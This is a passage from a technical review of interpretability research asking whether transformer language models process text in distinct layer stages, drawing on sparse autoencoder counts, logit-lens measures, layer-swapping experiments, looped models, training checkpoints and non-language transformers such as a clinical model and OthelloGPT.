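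The neuron counts help to explain the high early values in Liu and Deng's U-shaped output count for Gemma. Those values probably depend on tied embeddings, but GPT-2 ties its embeddings too, and its prediction neurons don't become common until the second half of its layers. The difference may be that an SAE has to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including the current token's embedding, while a neuron only adds to it. If so, the high early values reflect what the SAE has to reconstruct, and early layers may do little to promote tokens. Counting prediction neurons in Gemma would test this.

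Liu and Deng's output test covers only promoted tokens, so it would miss a latent that, like a suppression neuron, mainly lowers the scores of a coherent group of tokens. If such latents are common in the last layers, the SAE counts understate how output-related those layers are.

To test for sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Repeating layers from the second half made the final predictions more certain than the original model's, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth improved some benchmark results. The greater certainty fits sharpening, but it doesn't distinguish the last two stages, because it appears throughout the second half. Repeating any layer that moves the residual stream towards the final prediction could have this effect, whether the layer promotes likely tokens or suppresses unlikely ones.

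### How GPT-2, Pythia and Phi differ

The curves have similar shapes in the three older families but very different heights. In the layer where they are most common, prediction or suppression neurons make up roughly 3 percent of neurons in GPT-2, 10 percent in Pythia and 25 percent in Phi. A stage defined by these neurons is therefore much more pronounced in Phi, but even there most late-layer neurons are neither kind.

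Lad and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, which are about the same size, in more detail. After each swap, they checked whether a moved layer's update was more like its own usual update or that of the layer it had replaced. In the first half of both models, the MLP updates were more like those of the replaced layer, so they depended more on the MLP's position than on its weights. One would expect this if neighbouring layers were refining the same thing. About halfway through, the similarity to the replaced layer dropped sharply, and the MLPs became more specialised.

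This is the best evidence for a boundary in these older models. However, neighbouring layers' attention updates become more alike in the second half of GPT-2 XL and nearly perpendicular in the second half of Pythia 1.4B, so the two models may both change at the midpoint without entering the same stage.

GPT-2 XL's curves are also smoother than Pythia 1.4B's. One reason may be that GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia has 24, so the same overall change is spread over twice as many steps. Pythia also runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other. Lad and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the differences between models.

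### A change halfway through larger models

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer step in Llama 3.1 70B, which is about ten times the size of the largest model Lad and colleagues studied. They calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the vector it is added to. They interpret a value near zero as the layer writing something new, a negative value as erasing what is already there, and a positive value as strengthening it. The similarity is near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative until around the middle, where it abruptly turns positive.

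Two other measurements change at about the same place. The updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream, and the logit lens predictions start to approach the model's final prediction. The drop in size is probably at least partly learned. In a randomly initialised model, the updates' relative size should decline steadily from the first layer, but in Llama it stays high through the first half and then falls.

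This step divides the model into two parts, which doesn't fit well with the usual three. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the entire second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. If so, the late part begins at the midpoint, where the usual division would place the most abstract features.

This conclusion rests partly on experiments that skipped layers. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. But skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens hardly changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to compute little that can be reused at later tokens. Most of these results come from ten maths problems, though the general pattern also appears in other Llama and Qwen models.

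This can be true even though Song and colleagues found that written answers to maths problems depend on deep layers. A late layer may contribute nothing to later tokens through attention and still determine which token the model writes. If deleting the layer leads to a wrong digit, everything the model writes afterwards builds on that digit.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models do more computation in their later layers when problems are harder. They measured how strongly each layer influences the processing of later tokens, and calculated the average depth of that influence. The average depth didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts needed to answer a question. Computation seems to be split between the earlier and later halves of the layers in much the same way whatever the problem, although this test used only 20 examples per level of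 difficulty.

### Do the borders coincide?

If a model has stages, different measurements should change at the same layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located the transition to refinement in Qwen 2.5 models in three ways:

- the layer where the average similarity between updates and the residual stream turns positive;
- the layer where the gap between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
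- the layer where the top five tokens of the logit lens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

The table gives the relative depth of each on GSM8K problems:

| Model | Similarity turns positive | Gap falls by half | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

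In the largest model, the first and last of these borders are 13 layers apart. This may be consistent with the step in Llama, where the logit lens starts to change at the midpoint, because Hu and colleagues record when the change is well under way. But a change that starts near the middle and is only half complete at 80 or 90 percent of depth looks more like a gradual transition than a border.

The two logit-lens rules would also produce a border in a model that has none. If the gap shrank in a straight line from the first layer to zero at the last, it would fall by half at the midpoint. The rules can be unstable too. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the gap falls by half at a relative depth of 0.07 on GSM8K, but at 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in these measures.

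Lad and colleagues likewise caution that the borders between their stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. The evidence fits "hypothesis", the word for the four stages in the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), better than "framework", the word in the June 2025 version.

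Lad and colleagues' most direct test for stages compares every layer with every other layer. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts that have similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together doesn't change the result. Stages would appear as blocks of similar layers with sharp edges. They report blocks in several models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, but don't show that the edges of the blocks match the borders of their four stages.

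CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a block could come from a single direction that persists through many layers. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in the early and middle layers of Pythia-1.4B could produce such a block. Lad and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which should reduce this problem because the largest activations often occur on the first token. Repeating the comparison without the dominant direction would show whether the blocks remain.

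Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors. Each layer of the larger model was best predicted by the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. If both models had a few stages of nearly interchangeable layers, any layer in a stage of the smaller model should have predicted every layer in the matching stage of the larger one about equally well. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, so the way the vectors change may shift at some depth, but they seem to keep changing throughout the model.

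## Does the pattern hold across model families, sizes and training?

The best-matching layers in the two Qwen models were at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a deeper model merely spreads the same type of computation over more layers. If that is also true of feature types, the early-middle-late division should scale with the model's depth and look much the same in every family.

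A fair test would use the same SAE recipe and the same definition of each feature type for all models. Most available comparisons change the SAEs or the definitions along with the model. The answer also depends on how one matches layers between models of different depths.

### Layer number or relative depth?

Suppose that token-level features dominate the first 4 layers of a 12-layer model. In a 48-layer model, they might dominate the first 4, 8 or 16:

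| Border, 12 layers | Border, 48 layers | Measured by layer number | Measured by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Stays at 4 | Moves from 33% to 8% |
| 4 | 8 | Moves from 4 to 8 | Moves from 33% to 17% |
| 4 | 16 | Moves from 4 to 16 | Stays at 33% |

In the top and bottom rows, whether the border looks stable depends on the choice of axis. Averaging by thirds makes the top row even more misleading. If the share of token-level features is 100 percent up to the border and zero above it, the average for the first third is 100 percent in the small model and 25 percent in the large one. The large model would seem to have lost most of its token-level features, even though it has as many token-level layers as the small one.

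Depth may also need to be measured differently at the two ends of a model. Joining the pieces of a word might take one or two layers in a model of any size, and preparing the output might take a fixed number of final layers. Deeper models would then have more layers only in the middle, and neither layer number nor relative depth would line up both borders of the middle across models.

Some methods use relative depth in their setup. Liu and Deng calibrated their output count two thirds of the way up each model, which makes it less surprising that the average pass rates for the two Gemma-2 models are so close. This calibration doesn't guarantee the U shape that both models show.

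### Do the borders move with size?

The sharp break near the input doesn't show whether layers should be matched across models by number or by fraction of depth. It occurs in the first of 12 layers in GPT-2 small and the second of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, so in both models it is complete at about 8 percent of depth. Even in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, 8 percent of depth is only about three layers, so a break at a fixed layer would be hard to distinguish from one at a fixed fraction of depth.

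Changes in later layers fit a fixed fraction of the model's depth better. Arad and colleagues found that latents stop matching their input tokens about halfway through both Gemma-2 models, around layer 13 in one and layer 21 in the other. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons are most common at about 85 percent of depth, which would be layer 10 of GPT-2 small and layer 41 of GPT-2 XL. A border at a fixed layer, or at a fixed distance from the top, would not produce these results.

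It is less clear whether larger models have fewer token-level features. Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents become rarer with size, from 1.48 percent in GPT-2 small to 0.47 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 differs from Gemma in too many other ways for the first drop to be strong evidence about size. The two Gemma models are a better comparison, but their percentages represent only about 77 and 23 latents across each whole model.

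The larger Gemma model also has a narrower dictionary relative to its vectors, since both dictionaries have 16,384 latents per layer. In GPT-2, the share of single-token latents grew roughly with the 0.3 power of dictionary width. If Gemma follows the same rule, this difference would lower the share from 0.47 to about 0.41 percent, which is too little to explain most of the drop.

Cho and colleagues also say that the decline is steepest at layer 0, where the share falls from 1.35 percent to 0.50 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01 percent in Gemma-2-9B. These figures can't all come from the same detection rule. The 0.50 percent is 82 latents, which matches the count from their decoder-based rule and exceeds the strict rule's total for the entire model. The 0.01 percent can't come from the decoder-based rule, which finds at least 42 latents (0.26 percent) in every layer of Gemma-2-9B. Under the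 decoder-based rule, the share across all layers falls only from 0.62 percent in Gemma-2-2B to 0.55 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The rule's 1 percent ceiling might hide a larger decline, but the steep drop at layer 0 is not a reliable finding.

Removing single-token latents tends to do more damage in later layers, and this effect is more consistent across model sizes. With Gemma Scope SAEs, the rank correlation between depth and damage is 0.61 in Gemma-3-1B, 0.70 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.81 in Gemma-2-9B.

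Counts of single-token latents can differ even between models with the same number of layers. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-2B both have 26 layers, so comparing them by layer number or by relative depth gives the same result. Under the decoder-based rule, the count rises from 56 at layer 2 to 150 at layer 8 in Gemma-3-1B, but falls from 157 to 118 in Gemma-2-2B. The difference could come from model size, model generation or the SAEs, since the Gemma 3 SAEs probably come from the newer Gemma Scope 2 suite.

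Gemma Scope 2 would allow a much better test of the effect of size, because it covers Gemma 3 models of widely different sizes. Researchers could count feature types in all of them with the same rule and see which axis makes their profiles line up.

### Parallel attention and mixtures of experts

Tied embeddings probably explain much of the contrast between Gemma and Llama, but other differences between model families are hard to link to a specific part of the architecture. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in several ways besides its parallel layers, so comparing the two families' curves can't isolate the effect of those layers. That would require training two models that are identical except that only one has parallel layers.

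Any division between layers could be less clear in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in such a model has several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. One token might go to an expert that handles spelling while another, at the same layer, goes to one that handles topics, and an average over tokens would hide this difference.

No one seems to have counted SAE feature types by depth in a mixture-of-experts model. The nearest result is from an exploratory study by Csordás and colleagues of MoEUT, a model that combines experts with layers it reuses. They suggest that MoEUT might use its layers more efficiently than a standard transformer. Either the experts or the layer reuse could explain this, and the result doesn't show which features the layers contain.

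### Models that reuse their layers

A looped model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times. If a 12-layer block runs four times, the model has 48 virtual layers, and layer 3 also serves as virtual layers 15, 27 and 39. The weights of layer 3 would then have to work early, in the middle and late in the model. The model could spread one set of stages over all 48 virtual layers or repeat the stages in every loop.

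Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on four models: Ouro 1.4B, Huginn-0125, Parcae 770M and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to loop. They did not use SAEs. Their main measure is a mixing score, which describes how widely attention spreads over a text of *T* tokens:

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{H_i}{\ln i}$$

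Here *H_i* is the entropy of position *i*'s attention over itself and the positions before it. The score is 0 if each position attends to only one token, and 1 if each attends equally to all available tokens. Blayney and colleagues also trained probes to find the answers to multiple-choice questions in the vectors, and used the logit lens to see how close each layer was to a prediction.

In three of the four models, the stages repeat. Ouro's mixing scores rise and fall within each loop much as they do over the full depth of an ordinary Llama model. The converted Llama's first and last layers run only once and keep the roles they had in the original model, while the looped block repeats the middle stages. Broadly, the probes do best in the middle of a block, and the logit lens improves towards the end.

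The best-controlled comparison is between Parcae, which runs its block repeatedly, and a model of the same design and size that runs its block only once. Blayney and colleagues found similar profiles in the two models, so looping made little difference here. Both profiles differ from those that earlier studies found in older language models, and Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the architecture.

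The result for Ouro is partly due to how it was trained. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro's training scores a prediction at the end of every loop, not just the last one. Each loop must therefore end with vectors that the unembedding can decode, and the next loop starts from those vectors. This would explain why the early layers of Ouro's later loops make the logit lens less accurate and the later layers then improve it. The late part of the division appears wherever training scores a prediction, which supports the idea that it depends on the fixed ends of the model.

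Huginn is the exception. It has two layers at the start, a four-layer block that it repeats, and two layers at the end, for a total of 68 virtual layers with 16 loops. Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with a similar mixing profile, and the probes keep improving for about the first ten loops. Abstract information seems to build up from loop to loop in the same four layers, so a plot against physical layer number would not show the change.

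Blayney and colleagues think Huginn differs because it rescales the residual stream at every layer, which suppresses massive activations. But Ouro also rescales its residual stream, and its stages look ordinary. Huginn may instead differ because its four-layer block has little room for several stages, or because its training scores only the final output.

The repetition is only partly learned. If the vectors entering a layer converge to nearly the same values in every loop, the layer's attention must converge too, because its weights don't change. Blayney and colleagues found that randomly initialised 12-layer models can also converge, provided that each loop receives the original input again. They don't report whether those random models have anything like stages.

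Another experiment used small Parcae models in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. The models were trained with eight loops on average and never more than 16, then run for up to 128. The mixing profile stayed close to the one at loop 16 when ρ was 0.25, but drifted away when ρ was 1. Each model uses the same weights in every loop, so the drift must come from the vectors the layers receive. A layer's role therefore depends on its input as well as its weights.

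*From Growing to Looping* (2026) provides some evidence that the first and last layers need their own weights. It compares looped models with models enlarged during training by duplicating middle layers. Disturbing individual layers does little harm to the enlarged models. It does equally little harm to a looped model with four separate layers at each end and a four-layer block between them that runs four times. This fits specialised first and last layers with a more uniform middle, but these studies did not count feature types. Training SAEs on the same layer in successive loops would show whether its features change.

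### When does the pattern appear during training?

Heap and colleagues found that latents in deeper layers of trained Pythia models respond to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, but found no such trend in models with random weights. The pattern must therefore develop during training, and SAEs trained on saved checkpoints could show when.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. They matched latents between checkpoints by correlating their activations and kept those that stayed stable for at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which left 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, 73 percent of these latents were present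 in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger one. About a third had been weakly active before training began.

In the finished Pythia-160M, the content of these stable latents changes with depth:

| Layer | Stable latents | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | Word endings, connectives, fragments of characters |
| 5 | 16 | Legal boilerplate, nouns about causes, spatial words |
| 8 | 6 | Sentence openings, modal verbs |
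| 11 (last) | 0 | |

Some of this gradient may have existed by step 1,000, since most of these latents appeared early and their activation patterns changed little afterwards. But the labels describe only the final checkpoint, and the 51 latents are 2 percent of those active there. Each label is also based on only eight top tokens. Stecher and colleagues class the layer-8 latents as high-level discourse features, but one of them responds to "Although", "Despite", "If" and "However" at the start of a sentence, and someone else might call that latent token-level.

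The falling number of stable latents could come from how the SAEs were trained. Stecher and colleagues trained each one for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, which is only 256,000 token vectors if each example is one vector. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on too little text, description scores fell most in the deeper layers. The same problem could make deep latents harder to match between checkpoints. It is also unclear how much the decline in stable latents matters for the model's predictions. Removing the 32 stable latents with reasonably clear labels increased the prediction error by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, while removing the other 19 stable latents increased it by 0.91 nats.

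*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. One latent detects the fragment "ans" in words such as "vans", and its relative effect falls from 0.53 at the first checkpoint to 0.33 at the second and 0.15 at the third. Features that appear later in training respond to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. So features become more abstract during training as well as with depth. The two changes need not be connected, because training could make features more abstract by the same amount at every layer.

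To establish when in training the division between layers appears, researchers would have to count feature types at several layers for each checkpoint, including checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses a suitable schedule, training identically configured SAEs on checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese-English model from steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and from the end of training.

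When a study compares training checkpoints, changes in the SAEs could look like changes in the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) encountered this problem when applying SAEs to the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones, while SAEs trained separately for each checkpoint needed many more active latents. A dictionary shared by all the checkpoints avoided both problems but required many extra parameters. The residual stream may behave differently, but such a study should at least report L0 and reconstruction error for each checkpoint.

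The layers at either end of a model can differ in sparsity from those in the middle even if the model wasn't trained on next-token prediction. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* finds this pattern in BERT models, which were trained to fill in missing words.

### Does later training change it?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Cho and colleagues compare Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text from the much larger R1, so their comparison bears on whether the pattern holds after such training.

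Llama and the DeepSeek model look similar. The number of single-token latents per layer ranges from 1 to 328 in Llama and from 3 to 321 in the DeepSeek model. Removing a layer's single-token latents has a detectable effect on later layers for 10 of Llama's 32 layers and 11 of DeepSeek's. However, the detection rule allows at most about 328 of these latents per layer, so it can't detect an increase in the fullest layers. The comparison also leaves out abstract features, which reasoning training seems more likely to affect.

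Stecher and colleagues predict, but haven't tested, that further training will change the decoder directions of the stable latents but not what activates them. If they are right, comparing decoder directions would exaggerate the effect of post-training, while comparing the texts that activate the latents would show little change.

Researchers could use existing SAEs to test whether the profile changes with post-training. Lieberum and colleagues released some for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B so that researchers could compare them with those for the base model. Both versions have the same architecture and number of layers, so any difference in the profile would have to come from post-training or from the SAEs themselves. Running both sets of SAEs on both models would help to separate these two causes.

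### Transformers trained on medical records and board games

If the division comes from language, it should be missing in transformers trained on other kinds of data. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each token is an event such as a diagnosis, a drug or a test result within a certain range. They trained SAEs with the same settings throughout the model, but compared feature complexity only at layer 0, which is the raw input, and layer 6, which follows six of the eight layers. These results are for INSPECT, a set of outpatient records:

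| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that respond to one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Some layer-6 latents look like clinical concepts. One, from a model trained on intensive-care records, responds to three kinds of sedating drugs that doctors often give together to patients on ventilators. Other latents there still respond mostly to one kind of event, such as a normal sodium level or a prescription for warfarin. Most layer-6 latents are less mixed than you might conclude from the last row, since 92.2 percent get more than half their activation from a single category.

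The shift from single tokens to groups therefore doesn't require language, but the table exaggerates how much the model has learned. Latents computed from the raw input are almost bound to be token-level. Single-token latents are also easy to learn because INSPECT has only 220 token types and the SAE has 3,072 latents. Comparison with a randomly initialised FlatASCEND would show how much of the increase at layer 6 comes from training.

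Two layers are also too few to tell a gradual change from a step. Sainsbury and colleagues do report how well the SAEs reconstruct the vectors at all ten points they measured, and there is no obvious border in either dataset. On INSPECT, the variance explained falls smoothly from 100 percent at the input to 84.8 percent at layer 6, then recovers slightly to 86.0 percent. They call this a U-curve and say that it also appears in the intensive-care data, but there the variance explained keeps falling until the last point, where it is 88.4 percent.

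The SAEs also become less reproducible with depth. Across three random seeds, 42.3 percent of latents matched at layer 0, 21.0 percent at layer 6 and 19.8 percent after the last layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2, where deeper layers had fewer unstable latents, but they used a different measure. Seed effects could therefore distort the depth profile in different directions in different models.

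*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar progression in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games of Othello. Each token is a move. Players place discs and flip their opponent's, so the model has to combine many moves to work out who owns each square. Du and colleagues trained SAEs from ten seeds and selected the latents that best predicted whether a square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's.

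At layer 1, these latents mostly concern corners and edges, but at layers 2 and 4 more of them concern the centre, where discs flip often. Du and colleagues describe this as a shift from the shape of the board to the changing state of the game. It also resembles the shift from token-level to context-dependent features in language models. No move can flip a disc in a corner, so the single move that placed it determines its owner, while the owner of a central square can depend on many moves.

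They also looked for latents that predict whether a disc is safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. These are most common in layers 2 to 4 and rare in layer 1 and from layer 5 on. This is the closest OthelloGPT comes to having distinct middle layers, but the details varied between the two seeds. The latents may simply detect combinations of edges and corners, which are often safe.

Neither study tests the claim about late layers. OthelloGPT would be convenient for testing it because the correct output is known exactly, since the model should favour all the legal moves at each turn and no others. One could count the latents at each layer that promote a legal move, then repeat the count in a randomly initialised copy of the model.
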